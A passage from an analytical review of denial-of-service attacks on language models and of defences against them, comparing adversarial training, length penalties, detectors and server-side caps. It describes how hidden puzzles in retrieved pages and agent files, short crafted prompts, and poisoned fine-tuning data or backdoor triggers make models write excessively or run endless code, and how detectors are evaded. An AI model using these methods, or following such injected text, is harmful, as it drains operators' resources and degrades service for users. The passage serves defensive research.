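| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 364 | 850 | 1,980 |

Engorgio lengthened R1-7b's output by about a third and more than tripled gpt-oss-20b's, but the repetition attack shortened QwQ-32b's. Miao and colleagues explain that a model picks each token partly at random, so one unexpected token can divert the reply from what the attacker planned. They ran the older attacks for comparison with their own, and Engorgio's designers might have got longer outputs from it. All three models are reasoning models, which write a lot even without an attack.

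Models that accept images can be attacked in the same way through those images. *ChronoPatch* (2026) describes altered images that raised the response time of several such models by 48% to 293% on a standard set of photographs. Much of the extra text was repetition. The attacker needs to see only the model's final responses. An attacker may not need access to the target while preparing the image. In *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024), images and videos made to lengthen one model's output also lengthened the output of others.

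### The missing experiment

The two 2026 surveys are likely places to find any test of adversarial training on a text generator, but neither cites one in its discussion of this defence. Gu and colleagues give two examples of robust training, the object-detector defence and the expedited training of early-exit BERT models, and neither involves a model that generates text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention adversarial training once in their review of mitigations, citing the same object-detector study.

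Researchers who develop new attacks don't seem to test adversarial training either. In their main comparison, Miao and colleagues test two prompts that ask for concise reasoning and one defence that intervenes while the model is writing, none of which retrains the model. The most effective of the three was one of the prompts, but R1-7b's output under the Chatter attack was still 12 times its normal length on GSM8K when that prompt was used.

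The closest existing practice is training models not to repeat themselves. Unlikelihood training, from 2019, penalises repeated tokens. Repetition Dropout randomly hides repeated words from the model during training, so it relies on them less. HAPAX, from 2025, removes from the training objective tokens that the model could predict by copying a pattern from earlier in the text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that changes to training may offer "more stable, fundamental mitigation" than controls applied while the model writes, because such changes address the cause of the repetition. But they also cite later work arguing that a penalty may not fully correct a model's tendency to repeat.

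These methods were designed to reduce repetition that occurs without an attacker. They aren't adversarial training, because they don't search for prompts that bring the loops back. Their success on ordinary text is weak evidence that they would work against prompts optimised to cause repetition.

### Whether the training is feasible

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, are much more pessimistic about training. Their paper is mainly about attacking the software that schedules requests, but in an appendix they discuss defences and call adversarial training of language models "practically infeasible". They cite the computation it would take for models with 70 billion parameters or more, and an "unknown risk of degrading general capabilities".

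They report no experiment and no cost estimate. The only success they cite is the object-detector defence, which four of the five authors helped to develop, so they know the method at first hand, but only for images. For adversarial training in general, they cite the 2019 paper *Adversarial Training for Free!*, which proposed a way to avoid most of the extra computation for image classifiers. They attacked models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a size that many organisations run themselves. Even if they are right about the largest models, the cost might be acceptable for models of this size.

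The concern about computation is still reasonable, because finding hostile text takes a lot of it. A common search method, which Miao and colleagues also use, changes a prompt one token at a time. In each round it uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a batch of them, and keeps the best. A search with 200 rounds and 100 candidates in each would need 20,000 passes through the network to produce one training example, compared with about eleven passes per weight adjustment in image training. Attacks that work without gradients also take a lot of computation. *ChronoPatch* achieved 91% to 93% of its final gain in length with 20,000 to 40,000 queries, depending on the model.

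Another difficulty is that the developer can directly measure how long a reply a prompt causes only by letting the model write it, which may take thousands of tokens for every candidate prompt. Miao and colleagues avoid this by optimising mainly for a short opening phrase that tends to lead to a long reply, and a developer could do the same in training. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a low value of their search objective guarantees a long expected reply. This is the guarantee an attacker needs, but a developer needs one that replies stay short whenever the objective is high, which the theorem doesn't provide.

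Work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, suggests another way to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. In 2024, researchers began to replace the search over words with a search over numbers inside the model. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its later layers produce further lists, called activations. The search can adjust these numbers gradually, as it does pixels, so it needs only a few steps. The developer then trains the model to refuse the harmful request despite the altered numbers. By 2025, some researchers were combining this faster search with a search over real words, because altered embeddings may not correspond to anything a user could type.

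This work weakens the claim that adversarial fine-tuning of language models generally takes too much computation, but it doesn't show that such fine-tuning limits the computation a model uses to answer prompts. Neither survey reports output length or computation under attack for models adversarially fine-tuned against jailbreaks. Such fine-tuning could shorten some replies by teaching the model to refuse more often, because refusals are usually short. But a prompt that lengthens the answer to a harmless mathematics problem contains nothing the model is trained to refuse.

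A developer who adapted the method would need a different target response. For an ordinary question with hostile text attached, there is an obvious one, the model's normal answer to the question alone, including the end-of-sequence token. Training on such pairs would teach the model to ignore the attached text:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \max_{a \in A} \; -\log p_{\theta}\big(y_x \mid a, x\big) \Big]$$

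Here *x* is the question, *a* is the hostile text from an allowed set *A*, and $y_x$ is the normal answer, which the developer stores before training. The inner maximization searches for the text that makes the normal answer least likely. This is the standard adversarial loss, so the search may find text that causes a wrong answer rather than a long one. The developer would probably have to give extra weight to the end-of-sequence token, or search separately for text that delays it.

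There is no such target when the request itself calls for a long reply. Wang, Fan and colleagues tested ordinary, readable instructions that require a lot of writing. Across 1,000 variations tested on Qwen3-8B, the reply was on average 11.8 times as long as the prompt. They estimate that such prompts cost 100 to 500 times less to produce than optimised prompts and lead to replies of comparable length. An attacker could therefore respond to adversarial training by asking for a long document instead of using strange text. A model that refused such requests would also refuse honest users who want a long document.

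The risk to general capabilities is harder to judge. Adversarial training often lowered the accuracy of detectors and early-exit classifiers on clean inputs by several points, and sometimes by many more, so the concern is plausible. A chat model also has many more abilities that training could damage than a two-label classifier does. But Wang, Fan and colleagues themselves call the risk unknown, and a developer could measure it on a small model at moderate cost.

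### What poisoning reveals about length

The best evidence that training controls output length comes from an attack on the training itself. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first measured how much models write when simply told to write a lot. They gave seven models 125 plain instructions of five kinds, such as repeating a phrase, counting upwards or writing a long article. The instructions asked for between 1,000 and 16,000 repetitions, numbers, words or other items. The table shows the average output in tokens for four of the models when asked for 16,000 items.

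| Model | Repeat a phrase | Count upwards | Write a long article | All five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 46 | 1,208 | 348 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 4,096 | 1,057 | 1,146 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3,428 | 3,061 | 1,248 | 1,689 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 457 | 2,015 | 1,386 | 908 |

Asking for more items made little difference to the length of the output. GPT-4o wrote 372 tokens on average when asked for 1,000 items and 348 when asked for 16,000. Across all the instructions, every model averaged less than 2,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues conclude that a model's output can't exceed the longest reply in its supervised fine-tuning data, the example conversations that teach it how to answer users. Earlier work on long-form writing had reached a similar conclusion.

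"Can't exceed" is too strong, because the averages include some very long replies. When asked to count to 2,000 or beyond, GPT-3.5 wrote 4,096 tokens every time, which was the most its token cap allowed, so the cap stopped it rather than its training. Gao and colleagues also couldn't compare these lengths with the longest examples in OpenAI's training data, because they had no access to it.

They tested the explanation by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further, on ten examples. Nine were ordinary, and one was poisoned with a reply that repeated a phrase at length. Making this reply longer made the fine-tuned model's replies to repetition requests longer, but didn't change the length of its replies to the other four kinds of request.

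In the main experiment, the poisoned reply was as long as the model's token cap allowed. Gao and colleagues compared the result with that of fine-tuning on ten ordinary examples. The next table gives the average output length in tokens and GPT-4's quality score, out of 10, for replies to ordinary requests.

| Model | Fine-tuning examples | Repetition requests | Ordinary requests | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
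| GPT-4o | 10 ordinary | 489 | 321 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9 ordinary, 1 poisoned | 16,384 | 316 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 ordinary | 584 | 462 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 ordinary, 1 poisoned | 16,384 | 450 | 9.7 |

The attack cost less than a dollar through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Afterwards, on all 100 test requests, both models wrote until they reached the cap, regardless of how many repetitions were requested. GPT-4o's output was 34 times its previous length, but Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack reaches the cap, the increase mostly reflects how far the cap is above the length of a normal reply.

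Other kinds of poisoned example worked less well. After training on a single counting example, the model reached the cap when given the same instruction, but not reliably when the instruction used other numbers. Examples of long articles and source code failed even when Gao and colleagues included up to five in a set of ten. They conclude that a regular pattern is easier to teach.

Gao and colleagues tested no defence and call for research on one. Their results suggest that changing when a model stops writing doesn't require retraining on a massive scale, which somewhat weakens the objection that defensive fine-tuning is too expensive. The results also suggest that the protection might be narrow. If training on one long repetition example affects only repetition requests, training on short replies to one attack may not protect against another.

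The protection could also be temporary. A company that fine-tunes a hardened model on its own data might accidentally remove the hardening, since one example in ten was enough to change GPT-4o. In another test, Gao and colleagues removed only the end-of-sequence token from ordinary replies. Doing this to 1% of the examples had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's average output from 125 tokens to 2,843 when a chosen phrase was in the prompt. At 5%, Llama-2-7B-Chat's output also rose, to 2,122 tokens. Carelessly prepared training data could contain the same flaw, so a developer would need to retest a model's output length after every round of fine-tuning.

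It would be a mistake to conclude that shortening replies under attack is as easy as lengthening them. The attacker has to succeed with only one kind of request, while the developer has to protect against all of them. The attacker can also make the end-of-sequence token less likely at every position in a reply. A developer can't simply do the reverse. Suppose training added a chance *q* of stopping after each token. A reply would then get through *n* tokens without being cut short with probability

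$$(1-q)^n$$

If the chance of stopping at each token, *q*, were 0.001, a reply that would otherwise never end would stop after 1,000 tokens on average. But a normal answer that needs 1,000 tokens would be cut short 63% of the time, and one that needs 100 tokens about 10% of the time. The developer therefore has to raise the chance of stopping only where the answer is complete, and the model has to detect that point even when a hostile prompt has disturbed its predictions.

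The limit that Gao and colleagues observed in 2024 was also never designed as a defence. Developers have since trained models to write long documents. The plain instructions in the strongest group that Wang, Fan and colleagues used in 2026 typically drew responses of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, well above the averages in the 2024 tests. A developer who kept training examples short for security would give up a feature that customers pay for.

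One model in the 2026 experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, seems to resist these attacks. Requests designed to make it produce long outputs didn't delay the first token of other users' replies. Wang, Fan and colleagues attribute this to a maximum context of 8,192 tokens and the model's tendency to end its replies earlier than similar models do, but they didn't test the two explanations separately. The context limit presumably came from their setup, because Meta released Llama 3.1 with a context window of 128,000 tokens. The tendency to end replies earlier would be a benefit of training, although nobody trained the model for this purpose.

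### Backdoors that the search would miss

Adversarial training can protect only against inputs like those its search finds. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a short phrase. Gao and colleagues planted backdoors in four open models, acting as a dishonest publisher who controls all of the fine-tuning. With 1% of the training examples poisoned, Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote 133 tokens on average in reply to ordinary requests and 16,384 when the trigger was present. The backdoor did not change the quality of its ordinary replies.

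An operator who downloaded this model and tested it on ordinary prompts would see nothing wrong. Adversarial training might not help either. If the trigger were three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, it would be one of a trillion combinations, and a search that starts from ordinary prompts would be unlikely to find it. Gao and colleagues found that a different phrase, or a different position in the prompt, worked about equally well, so the operator couldn't guess what to look for. A search that followed gradients towards longer output might still find some triggers, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

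Backdoors can target reasoning models too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list BadThink (2025), in which a trigger makes the model reason excessively. Ordinary adversarial examples show how a model responds to unusual wording, but they wouldn't reveal a behaviour triggered by one secret phrase. Gu and colleagues warn that attacks planted during training may also survive later fine-tuning, which would include fine-tuning meant as a defence.

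A backdoor can exhaust resources without lengthening the output. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues poisoned models that write and run computer programs. In 100% of tests with the trigger present, the models wrote a short program that never finishes, which occupied the computer until something else stopped it. Because the reply contained few tokens, neither a token count nor training for shorter replies would have caught the problem. The smaller model's success rate on one benchmark of ordinary programming tasks barely changed, from 19.2% to 19.1%.

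## Language models that reason before answering

An attacker can make a reasoning model write thousands of extra reasoning tokens while it still answers correctly. Developers have trained such models to reason more briefly, and to stop when a question can't be answered. But no published study appears to have trained a reasoning model on attacks that prolong its reasoning and then attacked it again. Such training could weaken a model against attacks that aim for a wrong answer, because longer reasoning sometimes helps it resist them.

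### Hidden puzzles in retrieved text

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) attacked applications that read outside material before answering, such as a chatbot that looks up web pages. The attacker hides an unrelated puzzle in a page, with a pretext for solving it. When a user's question leads the application to that page, the model works through the puzzle in its reasoning, which the user usually can't see, and then answers the question normally. The company running the application often pays for the extra tokens, since many of its users pay a flat fee or nothing.

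The basic version of the attack uses the same text on every page. The table gives results for six of the nine models tested, on two sets of factual questions with Wikipedia text attached.

| Model | FreshQA: reasoning tokens | FreshQA: accuracy | SQuAD: reasoning tokens | SQuAD: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 | 100% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 89% → 87% | 220 → 4,450 | 100% → 100% |
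| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 | 100% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 76% → 72% | 160 → 6,120 | 97% → 97% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 | 97% → 98% |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 | 60% → 60% | 260 → 3,490 | 99% → 98% |

The largest increase was 46-fold, for o1 on SQuAD. The model's smallest increase on the study's five tasks was 6-fold, but it wrote between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens under attack on all of them. The puzzle took about the same amount of reasoning each time, so the ratio mostly reflects how little the user's own question needed.

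Accuracy usually changed by a few points, but there were exceptions; for example, Claude 3.7's accuracy on murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%. When Kumar and colleagues searched for more effective puzzles, GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA rose to 27.7 times its normal length and DeepSeek-R1's to 23.3 times. They also hid puzzles in files that coding agents read. In the worst cases, reasoning rose 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in Codex and 12.7-fold in OpenCode. All three agents still passed every unit test.

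Newer models weren't more resistant. GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both used about 560 reasoning tokens on clean FreshQA questions, but under attack GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini 2,180. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

Kumar and colleagues did not test any defence that involved training. Three commercial or open-source guardrails, which screen prompts for malicious instructions, flagged nothing. They also used a language model to filter or rewrite the retrieved text. On problems that the model solved 60% of the time without an attack, filtering removed puzzles tailored to the page but lowered accuracy to 30%. Filtering failed against all-purpose puzzles, leaving reasoning at about six times its normal length and accuracy at zero. Rewriting did better, with reasoning at 0.5 to 1.5 times normal length and accuracy of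 40% to 50%. Kumar and colleagues call these defences largely ineffective, which seems too harsh for rewriting. The accuracy figures are all multiples of ten, so the samples were probably very small.

### Short prompts that resemble hard questions

An attacker with direct access to a model can put the attack in the prompt instead of hiding it in a web page. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles, rewarding it for puzzles likely to draw long reasoning. The puzzles were tested on eight reasoning models and two ordinary ones. Each puzzle was at most 256 tokens long, and the ten models wrote 18,759 tokens on average in response, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions. Problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, drew 11,926 tokens, so an honest user with a hard question can use almost two-thirds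 as much computation as the attacker.

Liu and colleagues also report an average amplification of 287 for their shortest prompts. They calculate amplification by dividing the length of the output by the length of the prompt, so the figure isn't comparable with the ratios in *OverThink*, which compare reasoning with and without an attack. Even a simple factual question has an amplification of 36 by Liu and colleagues' measure.

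Two kinds of detector were tested on attacks against Qwen3-32B. The first checked the prompt, using GPT-4o's judgment and a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability. The second used GPT-4o to judge the first 2,000 tokens of the output. The table shows how often the detectors flagged each kind of prompt.

| Prompts | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged from the output | Flagged by either |
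|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME problems | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| OverThink, all-purpose version | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| ReasoningBomb | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

ReasoningBomb therefore evaded the first detector 99.8% of the time, the second 98.7% and the two together 98.4%. The combined detector flagged legitimate contest problems almost as often as attacks. The detectors failed even though the attacking model hadn't trained against them. They were fairly simple, and a newer judge than GPT-4o might do better, but it would still have to distinguish attacks from legitimate hard problems.

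Each research team found the other's attack weak. Kumar and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb lengthened o1's reasoning by less than about a fifth, while their own attack, OverThink, multiplied it by more than 14. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B produced 2,555 tokens under OverThink and 24,024 under ReasoningBomb. GPT-5, though, produced 11,301 tokens under OverThink, more than under any version of ReasoningBomb. A developer who tested a model with only one of these attacks could badly underestimate how many tokens an attacker could make it produce.

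### Training for shorter reasoning

The most common training remedy is reinforcement learning that rewards brevity, which NVIDIA used in *DLER* to shorten answers without losing accuracy. Another is learned length control. For CoT-Valve, Ma and colleagues (2025) look for a direction in the model's weights that shortens its reasoning, so the developer can control the length by choosing how far to move along it. This reportedly reduced the average reasoning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225.

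Both results come from clean inputs, with no attack. In their survey, Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe this whole line of work as methods for making ordinary requests more efficient, which only indirectly reduce the resources that attacks consume.

Whether the savings would carry over to an attack depends on how the model saves tokens. If it learns to write each step more tersely, it should also use fewer tokens on a hidden puzzle, because the number of steps stays the same. If it learns to skip needless checks on easy questions, the savings would largely disappear, because the attacker doesn't send easy questions. An average for school mathematics doesn't show which of these the model learned.

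The weaknesses of length penalties described earlier also apply to reasoning models. The puzzles in ReasoningBomb don't need to have a solution, so a penalty applied only to correct answers may never affect them. If the penalty is adjusted for difficulty, developers may be surprised by which problems count as hard. In tests with three reasoning models, Kumar and colleagues found that Sudoku puzzles drew 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, more than twice as many as problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

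### Whether a shorter average means a lower worst case

Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on an average clean request, and an attacker can force it to use 20,000. Training then lowers the clean average to 300. The table shows two possible outcomes for a service where 5% of requests are hostile.

| Model | Clean average | Attacked | Average over all requests | Share used by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
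| Before training | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,950 | 51% |
| After training, worst case unchanged | 300 | 20,000 | 1,285 | 78% |
| After training, worst case falls in proportion | 300 | 6,000 | 585 | 51% |

A test on clean inputs shows the same 70% reduction whether or not the worst case has changed. If it hasn't, the service still saves a third of its tokens, but an attacker can occupy it for just as long with each request.

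A low average reply length on clean requests doesn't rule out some very long replies. If the average is 300 tokens, up to 1.5% of clean requests could use 20,000, because 1.5% of 20,000 is 300. The average sets no limit for hostile requests, because the attacker chooses the prompt instead of drawing it at random from ordinary traffic.

*OverThink* provides the closest measurement on a single model. OpenAI lets developers set o1's reasoning effort, and Kumar and colleagues ran the same attack at each level. At high effort, o1 used 810 reasoning tokens on clean inputs and 10,180 under attack. At low effort, it used 350 and 4,940. Lowering the effort reduced reasoning tokens by 57% on clean inputs and 51% under attack, close to the proportional case in the table. But under attack at low effort, o1 still used about six times as many tokens as it did on clean inputs at high effort. The test also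 changed a setting rather than retraining the model, and Kumar and colleagues don't report a separate search for puzzles that work best at low effort.

Comparisons between models are less encouraging. The next table shows the average output in tokens for five of the reasoning models Liu and colleagues tested.

| Model | Simple factual questions | AIME problems | ReasoningBomb, up to 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
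| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 24,024 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the shortest output on simple questions and the longest under attack. GPT-5 produced three times as much as Claude on simple questions but only about a quarter as much under attack. GPT-5 also gave by far the shortest answers to AIME problems, so output length on hard questions may predict the worst case better than length on simple ones. The three commercial models were each tested on only about ten factual questions and fifteen attack prompts, and differences between models don't show how training would change any one of them.

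A shorter average is therefore poor evidence of a lower worst case. The result for o1 makes some reduction in the worst case plausible, but a developer can find out how large it is only by searching for new attacks on the trained model.

### Training on flawed questions

Leaving necessary information out of a question is an easy way to prolong a model's reasoning. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models often wrote two to four times as many tokens on such questions as on complete ones. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 1,000 tokens on simple GSM8K problems, but more than 3,000 when a necessary fact was missing. Most of the models still failed to point out that the question had no answer.

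Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, automated this attack. Their program splits problems into facts and questions, recombines them, and keeps the versions that lead to the longest and most hesitant reasoning. A resulting problem might list facts about roses and then ask about pencils. They highlight a 26-fold increase in the length of DeepSeek-R1's longest outputs on MATH, a set of competition problems. The average length rose almost as much, from 355 tokens to 8,817. The effect was much weaker elsewhere. On simple arithmetic problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 455 tokens to 594.

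In their discussion of defences, Wang, Cao and colleagues suggest training models on incomplete or contradictory questions, so that they learn to decline or ask for clarification. They don't test the idea. Others have trained models in this way, mainly to stop them inventing answers:

- Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used a single arithmetic problem with missing information. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate a frozen copy of themselves that had instructions to decline such questions. Ten updates of the weights roughly halved the reasoning on unanswerable questions, and the models also learned to decline questions in history and graduate-level science.
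- *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward for stopping soon after the model first notes that something is missing. The average reasoning on unanswerable questions was 1,261 tokens before training and fell to 243 under one of the rewards it compares.
- *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses a reward that puts asking for the missing fact first, giving an answer that depends on it second, and declining third. This would suit honest users who simply forgot a detail.
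- *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) checked whether training on such questions harms ordinary mathematics. Responses to hard, answerable problems became shorter, and the share that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose slightly, from 86.4% to 86.9% for a Qwen3 model and from 76.7% to 77.8% for a DeepSeek model. A count of one success in eight could hide a drop in accuracy on a single attempt.

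These results are more promising than those for general brevity because the training targets a known cause of long reasoning. Li and Gu found that models often detect that a fact is missing but continue from an unsupported assumption, so the training only has to make them act on what they have detected. Their result also suggests that such training can generalise widely from one example. In the poisoning experiments, by contrast, a single example of repetition affected only repetition requests.

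However, the results come from testing the trained model on flawed questions without searching for the ones that would prolong its reasoning the most. An attacker could run the program from *Inducing Overthink* against the trained model to look for flaws that it fails to detect.

Some flaws are also harder to find than a missing price in a shopping problem. A logic puzzle with 30 yes-or-no unknowns has about a billion possible solutions, and a model may need thousands of tokens to establish that none of them works. Other attacks don't depend on flawed questions. The hidden puzzles in *OverThink* are complete and solvable, and the user's question is normal. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that plants contradictory material in the documents a system retrieves. Declining to answer whenever documents conflict would often be wrong, because legitimate sources contradict each other too.

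### Training on the attacks themselves

The most relevant existing defence was designed for prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains instructions for the model. OverThink is an attack of this kind. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes two ways to train a model to ignore such text. The first teaches the model to write the same response it would write without the text, which can mean training on thousands of reasoning tokens per example. The second, activation consistency training, teaches the model to produce the same internal activations it would have without the text, which avoids much of that work.

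The paper tested both methods on five families of reasoning models against attackers that adapted to the defence, including, for prompt injection, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Activation consistency training was the better defence against these attackers on nearly all targets and kept the models about as useful as before. The paper tested injected instructions and jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would stay short under OverThink. It plausibly would if the model treated a page with a hidden puzzle like the same page without one. The method offers no obvious protection against ReasoningBomb, because the hostile puzzle is the user's whole request and has no clean version to match.

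ReasoningBomb may help with another obstacle, the time it takes to measure the length of the reply to each candidate prompt. Liu and colleagues found that a full reply took between 23 and 191 seconds. They replaced this measurement with a small predictor that estimates the length of the reasoning from the model's internal state after it reads the prompt but before it writes anything. Given two new puzzles, the predictor picked the one with longer reasoning about 71% of the time, even on a model it hadn't been trained on. A developer could use a similar predictor to find hostile prompts more quickly during adversarial training.

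When Liu and colleagues measured the predictor's accuracy, they left out puzzles that reached the 16,384-token limit, which are the ones a defender most needs to find. The predictor would also become outdated as training changed the model, so the developer would have to refit it regularly and check some replies in full. Without a reward for variety, the attacking model wrote nearly the same puzzle every time, and a reasoning model trained against such an attacker might learn mainly to recognise that puzzle.

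### When longer reasoning protects the model

Shorter reasoning could make a model easier to fool. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reports what happened when o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer under various attacks. More reasoning generally made the models more robust, and in many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks and didn't adapt the reasoning to the form of the attack. They also describe new attacks on reasoning models, including some that target the length of the reasoning. Attackers who want to exhaust resources have a motive to prolong reasoning, but if longer reasoning prevents errors, those who want a wrong answer have a motive to shorten it.

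Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) partly confirmed the result in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They found the same benefit in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, by controlling how long the models reasoned. But when attackers could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because longer reasoning has more chances to reveal something the model should keep secret. If each 100 tokens had a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak would be about 1% over 1,000 tokens and almost 10% over 10,000.

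*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training. It attributes this to reasoning working better when the attacked input resembles something in the training data, so it recommends at least light fine-tuning on attacked inputs. For accuracy attacks, then, adversarial training and longer reasoning reinforce each other. This gives developers a reason to allow more reasoning, which an attacker can exploit to exhaust resources.

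The conflict is greatest if a model learns to reason longer about suspicious inputs. Suppose it uses 500 tokens on ordinary requests and 5,000 on ones that look like an attack. This might prevent many wrong answers, but anyone could then increase the computation tenfold by making a request look suspicious.

But the two goals don't always conflict. Under OverThink, most of the extra tokens went to an irrelevant puzzle, so a model that ignored the puzzle could avoid using them and still check its answer to the user's question. Long reasoning about a missing fact often didn't help, since most models still failed to identify the question as unanswerable. ReasoningBomb is a harder case because its puzzles look like legitimate requests for careful thought. A model trained to stop reasoning early on them might also stop early on an honest user's hard problem.

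## Limits on computation outside the model

An operator can limit how much computation a request uses without changing the model. OWASP recommends several such limits against unbounded consumption, including user quotas, timeouts and limits on queued actions. These guarantee a maximum, which training can't do, but they also affect honest users with large requests. Training faces a further difficulty because, according to a 2026 study of model-serving software, an attacker can make a shared server almost unusable with prompts that the model answers normally.

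### What each limit guarantees

With a token cap, the serving software stops generation after a set number of tokens, whatever the model would have written next. The limit therefore holds for every prompt, including those no tester has thought of. A timeout works the same way but counts seconds. It is less fair on a busy server, where a legitimate request may run out of time only because other requests have slowed it down. A per-user quota limits the requests or tokens one customer can use in a given period. Admission control determines whether to start a request, based on how busy the server is.

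Adversarial training can only make long replies less likely. Even if only one prompt in a million still draws an endless reply, an attacker who finds that prompt can send it repeatedly. A cap of 4,000 tokens stops every reply at that length. It works without detecting attacks, so it can't miss one as the detectors tested on ReasoningBomb did. It also needs almost no computation, unlike rewriting every input with a second model.

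Gu and colleagues rank the ways to control the length of a model's reasoning by the strength of their guarantee.

| Type of control | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hard enforcement | Token cap, forced termination, admission control | A maximum that the operator sets |
| Risk-controlled stopping | Stopping when more reasoning seems unlikely to help | Statistical, under stated assumptions |
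| Learned length control | CoT-Valve | None, only shorter reasoning in tests |
| Prompt guidance | An instruction to be brief | None, since the model may exceed the requested length |

This ranking doesn't include adversarial training. It would belong with learned length control, because it also changes the model's behavior without setting a maximum. The statistical guarantee in the second row is probably also weak against attackers, since they choose prompts unlike the ones used to set the stopping rule.

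A limit on output length guarantees little if the operator sets it too high. Gu and colleagues cite a check of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. An attacker could make the output many times longer without reaching that limit.

The position of a limit also matters. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit what enters an expensive step, from emission caps, which limit what leaves it. The limit on an object detector's final boxes is an emission cap and doesn't speed up the comparison of candidates. The best evidence for admission caps comes from TrackShield, a defence for programs that track objects between video frames. Limiting the objects that entered the matching step cut tracking time under attack from 140 to 13 milliseconds. But in a test with another tracker, a step before the cap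 still took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

In text generators, a cap on output tokens also limits the computation used for writing, because each output token requires one pass through the network. It doesn't limit the computation used to read the prompt, so the operator also needs a maximum input size.

### Limits that depend on a user's record

In *PD3F*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that tightens the limits for users whose earlier requests looked like attacks, rather than applying the same cap to every customer. In the first of its two stages, the software compares each finished request with normal ones by running time, graphics processor load, memory use, and input and output length. It then raises or lowers the user's reputation score, and users with higher scores go first in the next round.

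In the second stage, the score sets a soft limit on the length of the user's replies:

$$\ell_u = \ell_{\min} + \frac{S_u}{S_0}\,\big(\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}\big)$$

Here $S_u$ is the user's score, $S_0$ is every new user's starting score, $\ell_{\max}$ is the server's token cap, and $\ell_{\min}$ is twice the length of an average reply. With a cap of 4,096 tokens and an average reply of 300, a user whose score has fallen to half the starting value gets a soft limit of 2,348 tokens. Once a reply passes this limit, the software raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token, so the model is likely to stop soon.

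Zhang and colleagues ran the system on six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. With it, a server under an attack called AutoDoS completed nearly 500% more legitimate requests per unit of time than a server that took requests in order of arrival, and about 200% more than one that gave each user a turn.

The 500% figure comes from a server that handled one request at a time, a setting that Zhang and colleagues chose to make the defence as effective as possible. On such a server, one long reply delays every request queued behind it. Most modern servers handle many requests together, so the same attack would probably do less harm and the defence would have less to recover.

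Even without an attack, Llama 70B completed about 40% fewer requests per unit of time under the system than when requests were served in order of arrival, although the other five models ranged from 5% fewer to 24% more. An attacker could also get full-length replies by repeatedly opening accounts, because each new user starts with the full score, which by the formula gives a soft limit equal to the cap. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test of this.

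### What limits cost honest users

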